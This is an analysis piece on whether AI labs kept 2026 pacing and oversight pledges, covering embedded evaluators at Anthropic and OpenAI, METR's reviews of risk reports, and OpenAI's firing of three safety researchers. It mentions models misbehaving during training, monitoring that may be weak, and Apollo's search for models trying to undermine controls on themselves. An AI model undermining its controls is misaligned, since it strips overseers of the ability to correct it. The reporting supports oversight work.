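| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 |
| Meta | Muse Ember, a low-cost model | By November 9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol | Mid-November |

The dates for Meta's October models and Anthropic's models come from the companies' announcements. The others come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

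METR measures progress by the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported on November 20 that this "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Most of the tasks involve software, so the same rate may not apply to other work.

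None of this proves that the calls for pacing were insincere. A lab builds a model over many months, so most of the work on a model released in November probably took place before September. Altman and Amodei also called for slower development, and a company could start slowing down with its next training run while still selling the model it had just finished.

It is also too early to see a slowdown in METR's figures. At the current rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.7 between September 12 and December 5. If progress had slowed to half that rate on the day of Amodei's essay, they would still grow by a factor of about 1.3, and one unusually good model could hide the difference.

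In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) noted in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, after incidents in which their models misbehaved. These reports are more relevant to pacing than a list of releases, but they come from the companies themselves. Cotra warns that outsiders can't easily audit such claims, because companies don't make them in a standard form and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control.

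### Progress on embedded evaluators

Anthropic acted on its September promise six days after Amodei's essay. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting company Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members had workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

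Anthropic wrote that evaluators need to be independent and should not own shares in the company they assess. METR is a nonprofit, but Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI developers. Accenture's findings will be more convincing if METR or another organization can check them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people will work inside OpenAI. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI has limited what they can see but agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work.

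Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment to employee-like access. He noted that OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. The criticism is fair as of November, but a limited pilot is a reasonable way to start, since OpenAI has to protect its secrets and nobody has much experience with this kind of access.

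The access is useful only if it begins early enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Both companies' new programs can cover earlier stages, so they improve on the older practice of testing a model shortly before release.

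Google and Meta do not appear to have announced anything similar by early December, but they have let METR examine some of their practices. Both took part with OpenAI and Anthropic in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low while criticizing the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report.

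Anthropic published its next assessment, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined one part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to suspect that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

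This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers did it before METR's team gained employee-like access, so it provides little evidence of how well the new arrangement works.

In November METR examined the section on automated research with much better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research in the August report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but it should publish how its current models would have done under the old one.

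These reviews are evidence of Anthropic's openness. The company could have vetoed the October review but made no redactions to it. The reviews' safety findings are worrying, though. If the risk is low mainly because the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, that protection will disappear as the models improve.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI has had repeated disputes with its safety staff. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of its safety-focused employees had left by August 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Moving the work makes it harder to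 see who is responsible, though it doesn't necessarily mean less of it gets done.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's independent inquiry. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details.

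The researchers gave different accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns to the press about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

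Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate need to protect secrets, and someone who works on safety can still break the rules. Privacy may also limit what the company can say about former employees. But OpenAI has not published enough for anyone to check its account, and the researchers also have a stake in the dispute. An independent investigator with access to the messages and the company's written rules could settle much of it.

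The dismissals could make OpenAI less safe whatever the reason for them. If employees think they might lose their jobs for talking openly to an evaluator, the evaluator will learn less. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not stop working with METR, which it named as one of its assessors in November. Mowshowitz's question about the pilot is whether OpenAI has restricted outside auditors too much.

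### Share offerings and spending

OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The delay could spare the company some pressure from new shareholders. But it is weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI can still train new models while private and also had commercial reasons to wait. It was reorganizing its products, and Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue.

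Anthropic's own share sale in November broke no commitment, because the company had not promised to wait.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, challenged Anthropic's record more broadly in October. In Mowshowitz's summary, Calvin's list included:

- deals for $500 billion of computing power
- a team designing Anthropic's own chips
- heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research
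- the revised Responsible Scaling Policy
- a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on faulty configuration, which Anthropic later walked back

Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and had begun before his September essay. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. He listed choices that had cost the company money, including adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

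Both lists can be accurate because they mostly concern different things. Amodei's examples show that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety or security, but only the Mythos delay clearly slowed a model down. Much of Calvin's list shows a company preparing to develop AI faster. Ordinary business drives the race, so defending these steps as ordinary business doesn't address the concern.

### What would show bad faith?

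A company acts in bad faith if it makes a promise it doesn't intend to keep, or claims to be keeping one it has broken. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic did neither when it revised its policy, because it announced the change and defended it, but people could still reasonably trust its next promise less.

Anthropic's newer promises are specific enough to test. Evaluators would have strong evidence of bad faith if they found that researchers had broken the 14-day wait while the company claimed to be keeping it, or that the model it delayed for six weeks had not been ready to train. They would need access to internal schedules and usage records to check, and Anthropic's permission to publish what they found.

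For companies that have only endorsed pacing, opposition to a well-designed limit on every competitor would be more revealing than a new model.

OpenAI's four-month pilot with Apollo should end around March 2027. If OpenAI then gives the evaluators wider access, that would support its claim that the pilot is only a first phase. If it ends the program, or keeps access just as limited while calling it employee-level, Altman's September promise would look much more like publicity.
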